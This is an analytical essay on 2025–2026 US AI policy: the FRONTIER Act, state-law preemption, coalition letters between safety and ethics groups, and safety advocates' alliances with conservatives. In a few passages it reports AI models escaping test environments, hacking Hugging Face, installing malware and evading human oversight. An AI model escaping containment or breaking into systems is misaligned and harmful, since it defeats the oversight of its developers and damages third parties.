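Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with the same four co-sponsors. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes it as part of the larger Great American AI Act framework. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the developer could ask for a quick hearing and then go to court, and no federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. Both provisions look like a response to the Fable episode.

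The ban on state laws shrank considerably. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models. BillTrack50 summarises these duties as transparency, auditing and incident reporting. States would keep authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors. The narrower ban is close to what Bullock had asked for. A state law on biased hiring software would no longer be at obvious risk, since such software has little to do with catastrophic risk.

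| Proposal | What frontier developers would have to do | What states could not do | Federal duty to prevent discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's bill, October 2025 | Publish safety frameworks and model specs | Impose new duties on developers concerning discrimination, pricing, disclosure or mental health, for three years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | No frontier-safety duties among its main themes | Enforce "unduly burdensome" AI laws | None among its main themes |
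| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Publish and follow frameworks, report incidents, undergo audits | Regulate the development of AI models, for three years | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar, with emergency federal power to restrict a model | Impose new duties concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models | None in the published summaries |

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, has her own broader national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

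### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Congress for much more in his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. It would also let the government block dangerous training. Amodei opposed a general pause, but under his proposal a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these measures deals with discrimination, surveillance or work.

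In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". He had said the same about Anthropic a year earlier, when it supported far weaker state rules. Leicht had thought accelerationists would accept frontier rules more readily if safety advocates left out present harms. Amodei's main proposals left them out and Sacks still objected, but Amodei was also asking for much more than the light testing Leicht had in mind.

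The coming Democratic majorities and the sponsors' revisions to the House bill make Congress less likely than it was in June to directly trade away civil rights protections for frontier safety. But a narrow law could still hurt the ethics camp. Safety groups opposed the June draft partly because it threatened their own state laws. If Congress settles frontier safety separately, they will have less reason to help fight the next attempt to override a state law on discrimination.

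## Did fighting preemption make the camps allies?

Safety and ethics groups had been fighting preemption together since May 2025. Their open letters are the best record of that alliance because they show what the groups were willing to ask for and who would join them. Signing takes an organisation little effort, so a single signature is very weak evidence. Changes in who signed are more useful, particularly between letters in which groups opposed a bill and letters in which they asked Congress to write one.

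### Four letters against preemption

On 19 May 2025, 141 organisations asked the House to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Most of their examples were the ethics camp's usual subjects. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), their text as published by the National Consumer Law Center, covers algorithmic discrimination and automated decisions in hiring, housing, health care and policing. They also cited chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, and fake pornography of women and girls. Near the end they added "large-scale threats", such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They did not mention the safety camp's fear of losing control of AI.

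The signatories expected to disagree with each other about other parts of the budget bill, but on this provision, they wrote, "we are united".

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group that had signed first in May, published three more letters that year with much of the same wording. In June the signatories told senators in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) that no version of the moratorium was acceptable. That ruled out the compromise Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn reached a few days later. In July they told Trump the same in a letter with the same title, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The November letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), concerned the annual defence bill. The table compares these four letters with one that a much smaller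 group sent to Senate leaders in September 2026.

| Letter | Demand | Harms named | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2025, to the House | Remove the moratorium from the budget bill | Discrimination, harm to children, deepfakes, biased health decisions, fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons | 141 |
| 25 June 2025, to the Senate | Remove it in every version, including the one tied to broadband grants | The same | 143 |
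| 23 July 2025, to Trump | Keep preemption out of the AI Action Plan | The same | 144 |
| 19 November 2025, to Congress | Keep preemption out of the defence bill | The same | About 255 |
| 16 September 2026, to the Senate | Set binding federal safety standards, require independent evaluations, let states go further | Catastrophic and possibly existential risk, loss of control, crimes by AI models, products that endanger users | 20, plus five individuals |

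The first three totals count almost all the same names, so they are not separate shows of strength. The June letter added two names. The July letter added two more and lost Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Brad Carson's group.

The November list was much longer. Many of the newcomers were parents' groups, environmentalists, opponents of nuclear power and local campaigns against data centres. Demand Progress advertised this breadth in *250+ Orgs to Congress*. The AI Now Institute, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the Alliance for Secure AI also joined the list.

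The totals are a little inflated. Cornell University and New York City Public Schools appear on the November list, and a June 2026 letter against the Great American AI Act lists the Minnesota House of Representatives. These entries probably come from individuals who entered their employer's name.

### Which groups signed both years

The next table sorts organisations by their main cause, whatever they wrote in a particular letter. An AI safety group works mainly on risks from advanced AI. Affiliates such as Demand Progress and Demand Progress Action count as one organisation. The first column of names gives only examples, while the other two together list all 20 organisations on the September 2026 letter.

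| Main cause | Signed in 2025 but not in September 2026 (examples) | Signed in both years | Signed only in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, National Fair Housing Alliance, UnidosUS | None | None |
| Ethics research | AI Now Institute, Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Data & Society | None | None |
| Labour | Service Employees International Union, National Nurses United | None | None |
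| Consumer | Consumer Federation of America, National Consumer Law Center | Public Citizen, Public Knowledge | Consumer Reports |
| Child safety | Fairplay, ParentsTogether Action | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us | None |
| Conservative | None found | None | Institute for Family Studies |
| AI safety | None found | Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, Encode | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project |
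| Other | Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Mozilla, Greenpeace | Common Cause, Demand Progress, Economic Security Project Action, Issue One, Tech Oversight Project | CommonDefense.us |

Several of these choices are debatable. Encode began with a campaign against algorithmic bail decisions, and ARI works on children's safety and civil rights as well as advanced AI. If both were counted as "Other", the only safety group on any of the four 2025 letters would be the Alliance for Secure AI, which signed only in November. Humans in Control is counted as a safety group largely because of its name. Public Knowledge works on general internet policy, and Common Cause is mainly a democracy group, although it often signs civil rights letters.

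Twelve of the 20 organisations had signed at least one of the 2025 letters, and six had signed all four. Of those six, only Encode could be counted in either camp. The others were consumer, children's and progressive groups that would probably have opposed any policy that favoured large technology companies.

Safety groups were also a tiny minority on Demand Progress's lists of signatories in 2025, making up two of 141 in May and two of about 255 in November. They did more of their work against the moratorium with children's organisations. Encode AI, Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led 140 child-safety groups against it, and Blackburn publicised their letter. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, Encode and ARI also helped organise a protest by state legislators, along with Common Sense Media, a mothers' group and the Transparency Coalition.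 The Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies were absent from Demand Progress's lists but took part in the campaign, signing another child-safety letter on 30 June 2025.

Civil rights organisations also ran a separate campaign. In June 2025, more than fifty groups, including the ACLU and the NAACP, signed *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate*, from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. None of them was an AI safety group. One of their objections was that the moratorium might stop states from enforcing accuracy standards for facial recognition, which had already led to wrongful arrests of Black people. The two camps opposed the same clause in the same weeks, but mostly alongside different groups.

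### The letter of September 2026

By September 2026 a group of senators was negotiating an AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators had begun to disagree again about how far to go, though their bill was still the one most likely to lead to action that year.

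On 16 September, 20 organisations told Senate leaders what such a bill should contain, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked the government to set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, replacing those that companies write for themselves, and to require independent evaluations of models and audits. They wrote that Congress should set a minimum and leave states free to add to it.

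The signatories gave different reasons from those in the 2025 letters. After a summer in which AI agents had escaped human oversight and broken into other companies' systems, they wrote that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Public Citizen and Common Cause, which don't specialise in AI, endorsed that claim, as did the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that studies marriage and children. In 2023 the claim had come mainly from AI researchers and technology executives, and ethics advocates had treated it as a distraction. The five individual signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations.

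The signatories gave whistleblower protection and rules on chatbots for children as examples of other measures that deserved attention. They did not mention discrimination, hiring, housing, surveillance or work.

The omission matters less because the signatories also insisted that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Their advice would have preserved Illinois's ban on discriminatory hiring software. Dean Ball's 2025 proposal, by contrast, would have paused new state rules on algorithmic discrimination for developers. The signatories also had reason to keep a letter about frontier models to that subject. Civil rights groups wrote a long letter about AI legislation that July without mentioning loss of control, and nobody took this as hostility to the safety camp. Still, the signatories called their list a "minimum threshold", and Congress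 could meet it without doing anything about biased software.

### Who was missing, and what they were doing that week

No civil rights, ethics research or labour organisation signed the September letter. The Leadership Conference, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Lawyers' Committee, AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society had each signed at least one of the four letters in 2025. EPIC and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which work on civil liberties, had also done so.

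None of them has publicly explained its absence, and the organisers may never have asked them. Many were busy with another bill. Section 10509 of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a cryptocurrency bill, would have let financial companies test AI products while exempt from some lending, housing and consumer protection laws. The Senate was due to hold a procedural vote on 15 September. AI Now, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) were among the groups that wrote to senators opposing the section, according to CDT's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026). The Leadership Conference and the National Fair Housing Alliance signed a second letter on the same section. EPIC was also still contesting every federal attempt at preemption in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

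Some of the missing organisations had worked with the safety camp a week earlier. On 9 September, ARI and CDT led 28 organisations in asking Trump to publish the rules for his voluntary reviews of frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) lists the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Alliance for Secure AI among the signatories. Dislike for the safety camp is unlikely to explain why a fair-housing group would sign one letter led by ARI and refuse another a week later. The group may have had no view on standards for frontier models, or no time to form one.

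### Support for the other camp's demands

Safety groups also signed two letters in 2026 that asked for things the ethics camp wanted. In the spring, unions and labour researchers called on Congress to protect workers from discrimination, surveillance and job losses caused by AI, and ARI and Encode were among the signatories. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter was sent. By then its signature could hardly affect how the letter was received, but the institute evidently wanted people to associate it with the cause.

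The second letter, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), asked for more. On 16 July, its 30 signatories told House Democrats that any comprehensive AI law should include disparate-impact liability for both developers and deployers, compulsory bias audits, privacy rules and a right for individuals to sue, and should not preempt state laws. ARI was the only safety group to sign. Trump had issued an order against disparate impact, so this was the demand least likely to please Republicans, whose votes any frontier-safety bill then needed. But the letter was addressed to Democrats, and no one has shown that ARI spent money or lobbying time on the subject.

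Ethics groups also backed safety arguments. AI Now and Data & Society signed the June 2026 letter against the Great American AI Act, which Demand Progress published. The signatories argued that a company can only stop its model from helping to build a biological weapon by training it not to, so a ban on state rules about "development" could wipe out safety rules as well as civil rights rules. They also complained that the draft would not keep a single dangerous product off the market, as safety advocates had said of weak frontier laws since 2025. ARI, Encode and the Future of Life Institute did not sign, but ARI was campaigning against the same draft, so the list of signatories understates how far the groups agreed.

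In the second letter on section 10509, civil rights groups borrowed evidence from the safety camp. The nine organisations that signed Common Cause (2026) began with discrimination, citing National Fair Housing Alliance research in which leading language models steered Black homebuyers towards areas with fewer economic opportunities. They then cited an OpenAI model that had left its test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that had escaped from a British government test and installed malware in open-source software. They argued that if developers could not contain AI in a laboratory, Congress should not let banks try it out on customers with the law suspended.

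The comparison is weaker than it sounds. A technical test environment isolates a program from other computers, while a regulatory one exempts a company from certain rules. Software that only scores mortgage applications cannot hack its way out of either. The argument works better for AI agents that can act for a bank online. Still, the use of the comparison is a sign of how far opinion had moved since 2023, when Timnit Gebru and her co-authors accused the safety camp of exaggerating what AI could do. Civil rights advocates were now telling senators that frontier models could deceive people and cause harm even under supervision.

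### Petitions and whistleblowers

Some groups did more than sign. In 2025 ARI ran a petition against the moratorium with Public Citizen and Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. MacKenzie reports in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* that they collected 25,000 signatures in two weeks. The groups explained the campaign differently. ARI's Carson defended rules on transparency, children and artists. Alison Rice of Accountable Tech called the moratorium a "gift to Big Tech", while Ilana Beller of Public Citizen praised state legislators for acting when the federal government had done almost nothing. None of the three mentioned discrimination or catastrophic risk, the two camps' main concerns, evidently because these were less likely to persuade voters to sign than protections for children and artists.

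The camps also had a more specific common interest in protecting whistleblowers. On 2 December 2025, the day House leaders gave up on adding preemption to the defence bill, ten organisations and seven individuals wrote to Congress about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill to protect employees who report dangers at AI companies. Most of the organisations help whistleblowers in every industry. The individuals included former OpenAI employees Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent safety advocate.

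The signatories supported the bill but refused to accept it in exchange for preemption. Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which they signed, explains that many laws protect an employee who reports a violation of some other law. Suppose an engineer discovers that her employer's software breaks a state rule on automated hiring decisions. If Congress overrides that rule, she no longer has a violation to report, and the company may be able to fire her for complaining. California's SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law, but preemption would remove that protection too. The signatories' own examples covered hiring, housing and facial recognition as well as biological weapons and loss of control.

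Safety advocates badly wanted the whistleblower bill, but they said publicly that it was not worth losing state laws, including laws that mattered mostly to the ethics camp. However, no civil rights or ethics research organisation signed the letter, so it isn't an example of the camps working together.

The announcements of these campaigns mention no shared staff or budget. Each organisation kept its own spokespeople and priorities, and the partnerships usually lasted as long as the bill they opposed was pending.

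### Why it is easier to stop a bill than to write one

An organisation can join a campaign against a bill because it prefers current law, without agreeing with its partners about what is wrong or what Congress should do instead. The Senate Commerce Committee presented this variety as a strength in the title of *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Encode cited deepfake pornography and fraud against elderly people. In a sequel, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, the American Economic Liberties Project complained that the industry was also trying to override state rules through trade agreements. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now didn't even think the state laws were very good, and wrote in a statement against the moratorium that states were "just tinkering at the edges of the problem".

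Such groups can stay together while disagreeing about nearly everything else. In their June 2025 letter, the civil rights groups admitted that some signatories were still arguing about the state bills they wanted to save. Opponents also have an advantage because inaction by Congress suits them, and most bills there fail.

A group that helps write a bill must decide which companies it covers, who can enforce it, and which half to keep if a senator offers to support only half. Its partners may dislike those choices. Safety groups can accept a law that applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but such a law would miss nearly every company that sells hiring software. On enforcement, the Leadership Conference wants victims to be able to sue, while the September signatories asked for government standards and audits and did not mention private lawsuits.

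The number of signatures seems to reflect this difficulty. Four letters against preemption in 2025 and the one against the Great American AI Act each drew between 138 and about 255 signatures. The labour groups' letter, the Leadership Conference's letter to House Democrats and the September letter, which all asked Congress to pass something, each drew between 20 and 42. But the pattern is loose. The civil rights letter against section 10509 also tried to stop something, but only nine organisations signed it, and the totals depend on how widely an organiser circulates a letter and how long people have to sign it.

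The 9 September letter on frontier-model reviews is an extreme example of how little agreement a joint letter needs. One of its 28 signatories was Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group founded by the Koch brothers. In January, in *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), the group had told Congress to override certain state AI laws. It and groups that had fought preemption for more than a year could sign the same letter because they all thought the government's rules for reviewing AI models should be public. The signatories would probably have disagreed almost immediately if they had tried to propose rules of their own.

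The nearest thing to a joint programme was a set of principles. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought together conservatives, progressives, unions and religious groups in New Orleans, where they drew up *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its 34 principles cover subjects such as human control, concentrated power and corporate accountability, as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes. Both camps could support much of this, but principles don't specify which companies must do what, or what their supporters would give up to get them into law.

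Preemption most sharply raises the question of what each camp would accept in return, because neither rejects it in all circumstances. When Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025, Maya Wiley, the head of the Leadership Conference, responded in *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. She said her coalition would not accept any ban on state and local AI laws as long as there were "no federal safeguards to speak of", and asked Congress for strong federal protections centred on rights. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI has set a similar condition, that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. A bill with strict rules for frontier models, no disparate-impact liability and a ban on state frontier laws might satisfy Steinhauser, but it would give Wiley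 none of the rights protections she asked for.

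## Why did safety advocates court populist conservatives, and who objected?

Brendan Steinhauser came to the Alliance for Secure AI from conservative campaign work. That experience was valuable in 2025 because Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so no federal AI law could pass without them. The Republicans most open to safety advocates were populist conservatives, who distrust large technology companies and put family, faith, workers or nation first. By spring 2026, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, had signed a call to ban superintelligence, and safety advocates had helped start a campaign group that soon declared itself conservative. Some ethics scholars and progressive writers objected, but they mostly repeated older complaints about talk of human extinction, and few criticized the alliances themselves.

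### An elite movement without voters

The safety camp had little practice at winning over ordinary voters. For a decade its wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this helped its people find jobs in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The spending did much less to persuade the public. When the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, studied what people worried about, existential risk came last, behind job losses and the effect of AI on relationships.

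Safety advocates also had few Republican allies to protect them from David Sacks, although Leicht called the advocates "perhaps the least left-aligned, most pro-technology camp" among the tech right's opponents. Populists who worried about jobs were more hostile to the technology, but they had voter support.

The fight over the 2025 moratorium showed what populists could do. Senator Josh Hawley was one of the first lawmakers to say they had to "burn this proposal to the ground", according to Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Woolf writes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Bannon and others angrily contacted Marsha Blackburn's office about her compromise with Ted Cruz. Blackburn abandoned the compromise before the 99–1 vote, but gave children's safety as her main reason, so it is hard to know how much Bannon's complaint mattered. Still, safety advocates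 now had good reason to want Bannon as an ally.

### What conservatives feared

Safety advocates and populist conservatives agreed most easily on child protection. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher and school counsellor, told Woolf that the moratorium would have undone a law her colleagues had just passed to protect children. The Texas legislature meets every two years, so she could not have tried again until 2027. Paxton generally favoured light regulation, but she didn't want companies to "beta-test on our kids" and thought Texas should decide for itself.

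Bannon talked more about jobs. He told Elizabeth Mitchell of the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Trump was losing young voters partly because they feared AI would take entry-level jobs. In *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, Mitchell (2026) describes populist, pro-family and national security factions on the right that all opposed the accelerationists. Hawley was prominent in the national security faction because he wanted to stop China from getting advanced American chips.

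Populist conservatives distrusted technology companies. Bannon called the White House technology office "basically captive to the tech 'Broligarchs'". Many populists also remembered that social media companies had banned Trump in 2021. They used this grievance about censorship to argue for controlling the companies, though the accelerationist Marc Andreessen had used it to argue against regulating AI.

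The religious objection came closest to the safety camp's own concern because it was about superintelligence itself rather than a side effect. Steinhauser told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. "It's [about] man's place in the cosmos," he said. Joe Allen, a writer who spent five years as a correspondent on Bannon's *War Room* podcast, called trying to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors".

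But religious conservatives and safety researchers can support a ban for incompatible reasons. If engineers proved that they could control a superintelligence, many safety researchers would welcome it, while Allen would presumably still think it blasphemous. Not all religious critics want a slowdown, either. The Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly".

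### The people who made the connections

Several organisations courted Republicans at the same time. ARI looked for sponsors and allies in both parties. Mark Beall, president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, another bipartisan group, told Woolf that the defeat of the moratorium was the technology industry's first such loss that he could remember. Steinhauser's alliance spoke to conservatives in their own terms, about children and faith as well as catastrophe.

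One of the conservatives in these conversations was Michael Toscano, who ran the technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that later signed the September 2026 letter on frontier safety. He wanted the government to set up a working group on technology and the family, and a council where religious Americans could speak to Trump's science adviser. Neither body would test frontier models, so Toscano was pursuing his own goals as well as helping safety advocates with theirs.

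A few safety advocates were conservatives themselves. One was Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist and effective altruist, who spoke at the National Conservatism conference in September 2025 and called AI developers "betrayers of our species" and "apostates to our faith". He was speaking to people whose votes and audiences the safety camp lacked.

### The statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would be lifted only once there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). It would have no fixed end, unlike the six-month pause the institute called for in a 2023 letter.

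The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as the conservative broadcasters Bannon and Glenn Beck. Reuters mentioned the broadcasters in its headline, *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, Meghan Markle, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, also signed. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatories, including eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of Congress from both parties.

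Such a range of people could sign because the demand was so short. It left open who would judge whether scientists agreed, how anyone would measure public support, and how a government would tell superintelligence research from ordinary chatbot development. Legislators would have to settle all three questions, and Bannon and Rice might well disagree on the answers.

### Ninety people in a New Orleans hotel

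The Future of Life Institute tried for something more detailed at its January 2026 meeting in New Orleans, which produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 people met at a Marriott, and none knew who else was coming until they walked in. Max Tegmark, an institute co-founder, had sent the invitations.

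He had invited nobody from the AI industry. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed the institute's 2017 principles for AI research, but Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, told Nguyen that company interests tended to take over meetings like this. Allen attended and was surprised by how quickly people agreed. At least 94 percent of those present approved each position in the final text.

The declaration came out on 4 March. The Future of Life Institute now lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. Besides repeating the call to prohibit superintelligence, they want:

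- an off-switch for powerful systems, and a ban on designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human help or resist shutdown;
- tests of chatbots, before release, for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts;
- legal liability for developers and deployers, with criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children;
- no legal personhood for AI;
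- rights for people to see, correct and delete their personal data, including in training sets.

Bannon and Beck signed again, as did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the American Federation of Teachers. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, is also on the list, although the industry had no part in the meeting. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) names Meredith Whittaker among the first endorsers. She co-founded the AI Now Institute and now heads the Signal Foundation, so at least one prominent member of the ethics camp was willing to be listed with Bannon.

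The institute also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 80 percent chose "humans in charge", with strong oversight and limits, and 10 percent chose fast, lightly regulated AI. The wording favors the first option. A choice between strict rules and cheaper medicine, for example, would probably have produced a closer result. The poll is better evidence that the principles appeal to both parties than that voters would accept the trade-offs.

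### Humans First changes sides

Allen then tested whether such a coalition could work in practice. In 2025 he met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, and that summer they began planning a new organisation, Humans First. Zhang and a colleague incorporated it in January 2026, as Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* recounts. The centre gave the group a start-up loan, and it then became independent.

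At first Humans First had a left wing, led by Alexander McCoy, and a right wing, led by Amy Kremer. Kremer had co-founded Women for Trump and helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. In March the progressive newsletter Spitfire News reported from a town hall in a Manhattan church, where three organisers with backgrounds in left-wing activism spoke to just over fifty mostly liberal New Yorkers. Allen, who had voted for Trump, sat in a back corner.

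The arrangement didn't last. A month after one of its cross-party meetings, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, still mocked the group's "populist packaging" and pointed to organisers who had come from climate activism.

On 18 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser, had urged him in a letter to test and approve the most powerful models before companies released them. Many safety advocates wanted something close to this, and Trump's supporters trusted the people who signed the letter. But three days later Trump called off the signing of his cybersecurity order, and the weaker version he signed in June ruled out mandatory approval. Sacks and other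 industry figures evidently had more influence on him than the signatories did.

By September Humans First was planning a "Data Center Revolt bus tour" from Dallas, where Allen dominated a debate on AI at a conservative gathering. Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* describes Humans First as an anti-data-centre group. Concerns about electricity prices and farmland probably sway more rural voters than the fear of losing control of AI. But a state ban on data centres may only move them to another state, without changing what the models can do. The Center for AI Safety had helped to create a group that was effective with conservatives partly because it talked about issues other than AI safety.

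Some safety advocates had expected this trouble. In online discussions, they argued that much of the right's anger was about chatbots' liberal opinions, and that companies could change those opinions without making AI any safer. They also argued that populists would follow Trump whatever he did about AI. Alliances with the left had similar problems. In February 2026, a safety group and a left-leaning group organised a protest together. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quotes Phil Hazelden, a British programmer who fears AI could cause human extinction, complaining of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to support.

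### Old objections and new ones

Much of ethics scholars' criticism of the safety camp predates its work with conservatives and would apply whatever its allies' politics. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, which began as an event, Gebru said she was mainly interested in the "eugenics angle". The UC Davis School of Law, announcing one of her talks, summarised her view that people who promoted artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI able to do almost any mental task, wanted to replace humans with a superior "transhuman AGI".

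Allen's book, *Dark Aeon*, for which Bannon wrote the foreword, also attacks transhumanism. In the same talk, Gebru praised artists who resist AI under the hashtag #TeamHuman, which closely resembles the name of the "pro-human" movement that Allen joined. Despite this overlap, Gebru and Allen have not become allies. Gebru objects to ranking people by their supposed worth, while Allen objects to making a rival to God.

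In a Salon (2025) article about Bannon's warnings, the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated another familiar objection, that talk of superintelligence helps AI companies. His criticism applied to anyone who raised the subject.

Direct objections to the alliances are few. The AI Now Institute and the main civil rights organisations do not seem to have criticised the outreach in public. The best-known critics who mentioned it were Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in a May 2026 episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). They were watching a recording of a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had held the week before. When Tegmark joked on the panel about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", Hanna responded with "endless screaming at that".

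Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, a policy director at Northeastern University, accused progressives in Washington of an "enemy of my enemy is my friend fallacy" for befriending effective altruists because both disliked accelerationists. She admitted that she didn't know what Bannon believed. All three speakers were more upset about Sanders than about Bannon, and their main complaint was that superintelligence is "made up".

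That complaint has been harder to defend since an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face that July. A model can do that without being superintelligent, but systems that escape their developers' control are no longer imaginary. Maréchal's point about responsibility doesn't depend on the forecast. She said the panel treated the machine as the agent and left out the people who build it, deploy it and profit from it. But the Pro-Human Declaration, published two months earlier, had called for criminal penalties for some of those people.

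### Does an alliance make extremists respectable?

Maréchal made a broader argument the same day in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* (2026), writing that anyone who evaluates technology policy without regard to Trump's attack on democracy is engaged in "appeasement at best, and fascist collaboration at worst". The charge would cover both the New Orleans meeting and Humans First, though she did not single out either. A safety advocate who shares a platform with an organiser of the 6 January rally signals to others that the organiser is an acceptable partner.

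Some groups face a specific danger. *Spitfire News* reported that a Humans First organiser praised Blackburn's AI framework as an example of holding the industry to account. The newsletter added that she had strongly implied that another of her bills, the Kids Online Safety Act, was meant to keep children from becoming transgender by limiting what they could read online. Anger at technology companies can also turn into anger at immigrants. Woolf mentions that the far-right influencer Laura Loomer attacked the appointment of Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, and that much of Trump's base wants to keep out foreign engineers.

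Advocates have two main replies. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union, told Nguyen that legislators can resist one union but will be nervous when other unions, religious organisations and people from the opposing party demand the same thing. McCoy said at the Manhattan town hall that he had made "weird bedfellows" with people he disagreed with about practically everything else. The moratorium's defeat is decent evidence for this normal defence of coalitions, since Republican votes decided the result.

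The other reply, a sentiment Javorsky kept hearing in New Orleans, is that if AI goes wrong, we "will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues". This is reasonable if extinction is likely, but the two camps have always disagreed about whether it is. And a person whom immigration officers are already tracking with AI may not regard this tracking as one of the "other issues".

How much respectability someone gains by signing also depends on who they are. Bannon had a large audience and access to the White House long before the Future of Life Institute asked him to sign, and nobody has shown that his support for a ban on superintelligence won him new listeners for his other views. The objection is stronger against Humans First, because a safety organisation helped build it and it gave Kremer a staff, a title and a national tour.

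### What the declarations leave out

The declaration's principles cover monopolies, addiction, privacy, religious practice and family bonds, but none mentions discrimination. The word "discriminatory" appears only in a separate statement by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation. The institute supported the declaration and added its own list, which includes protecting workers' civil rights.

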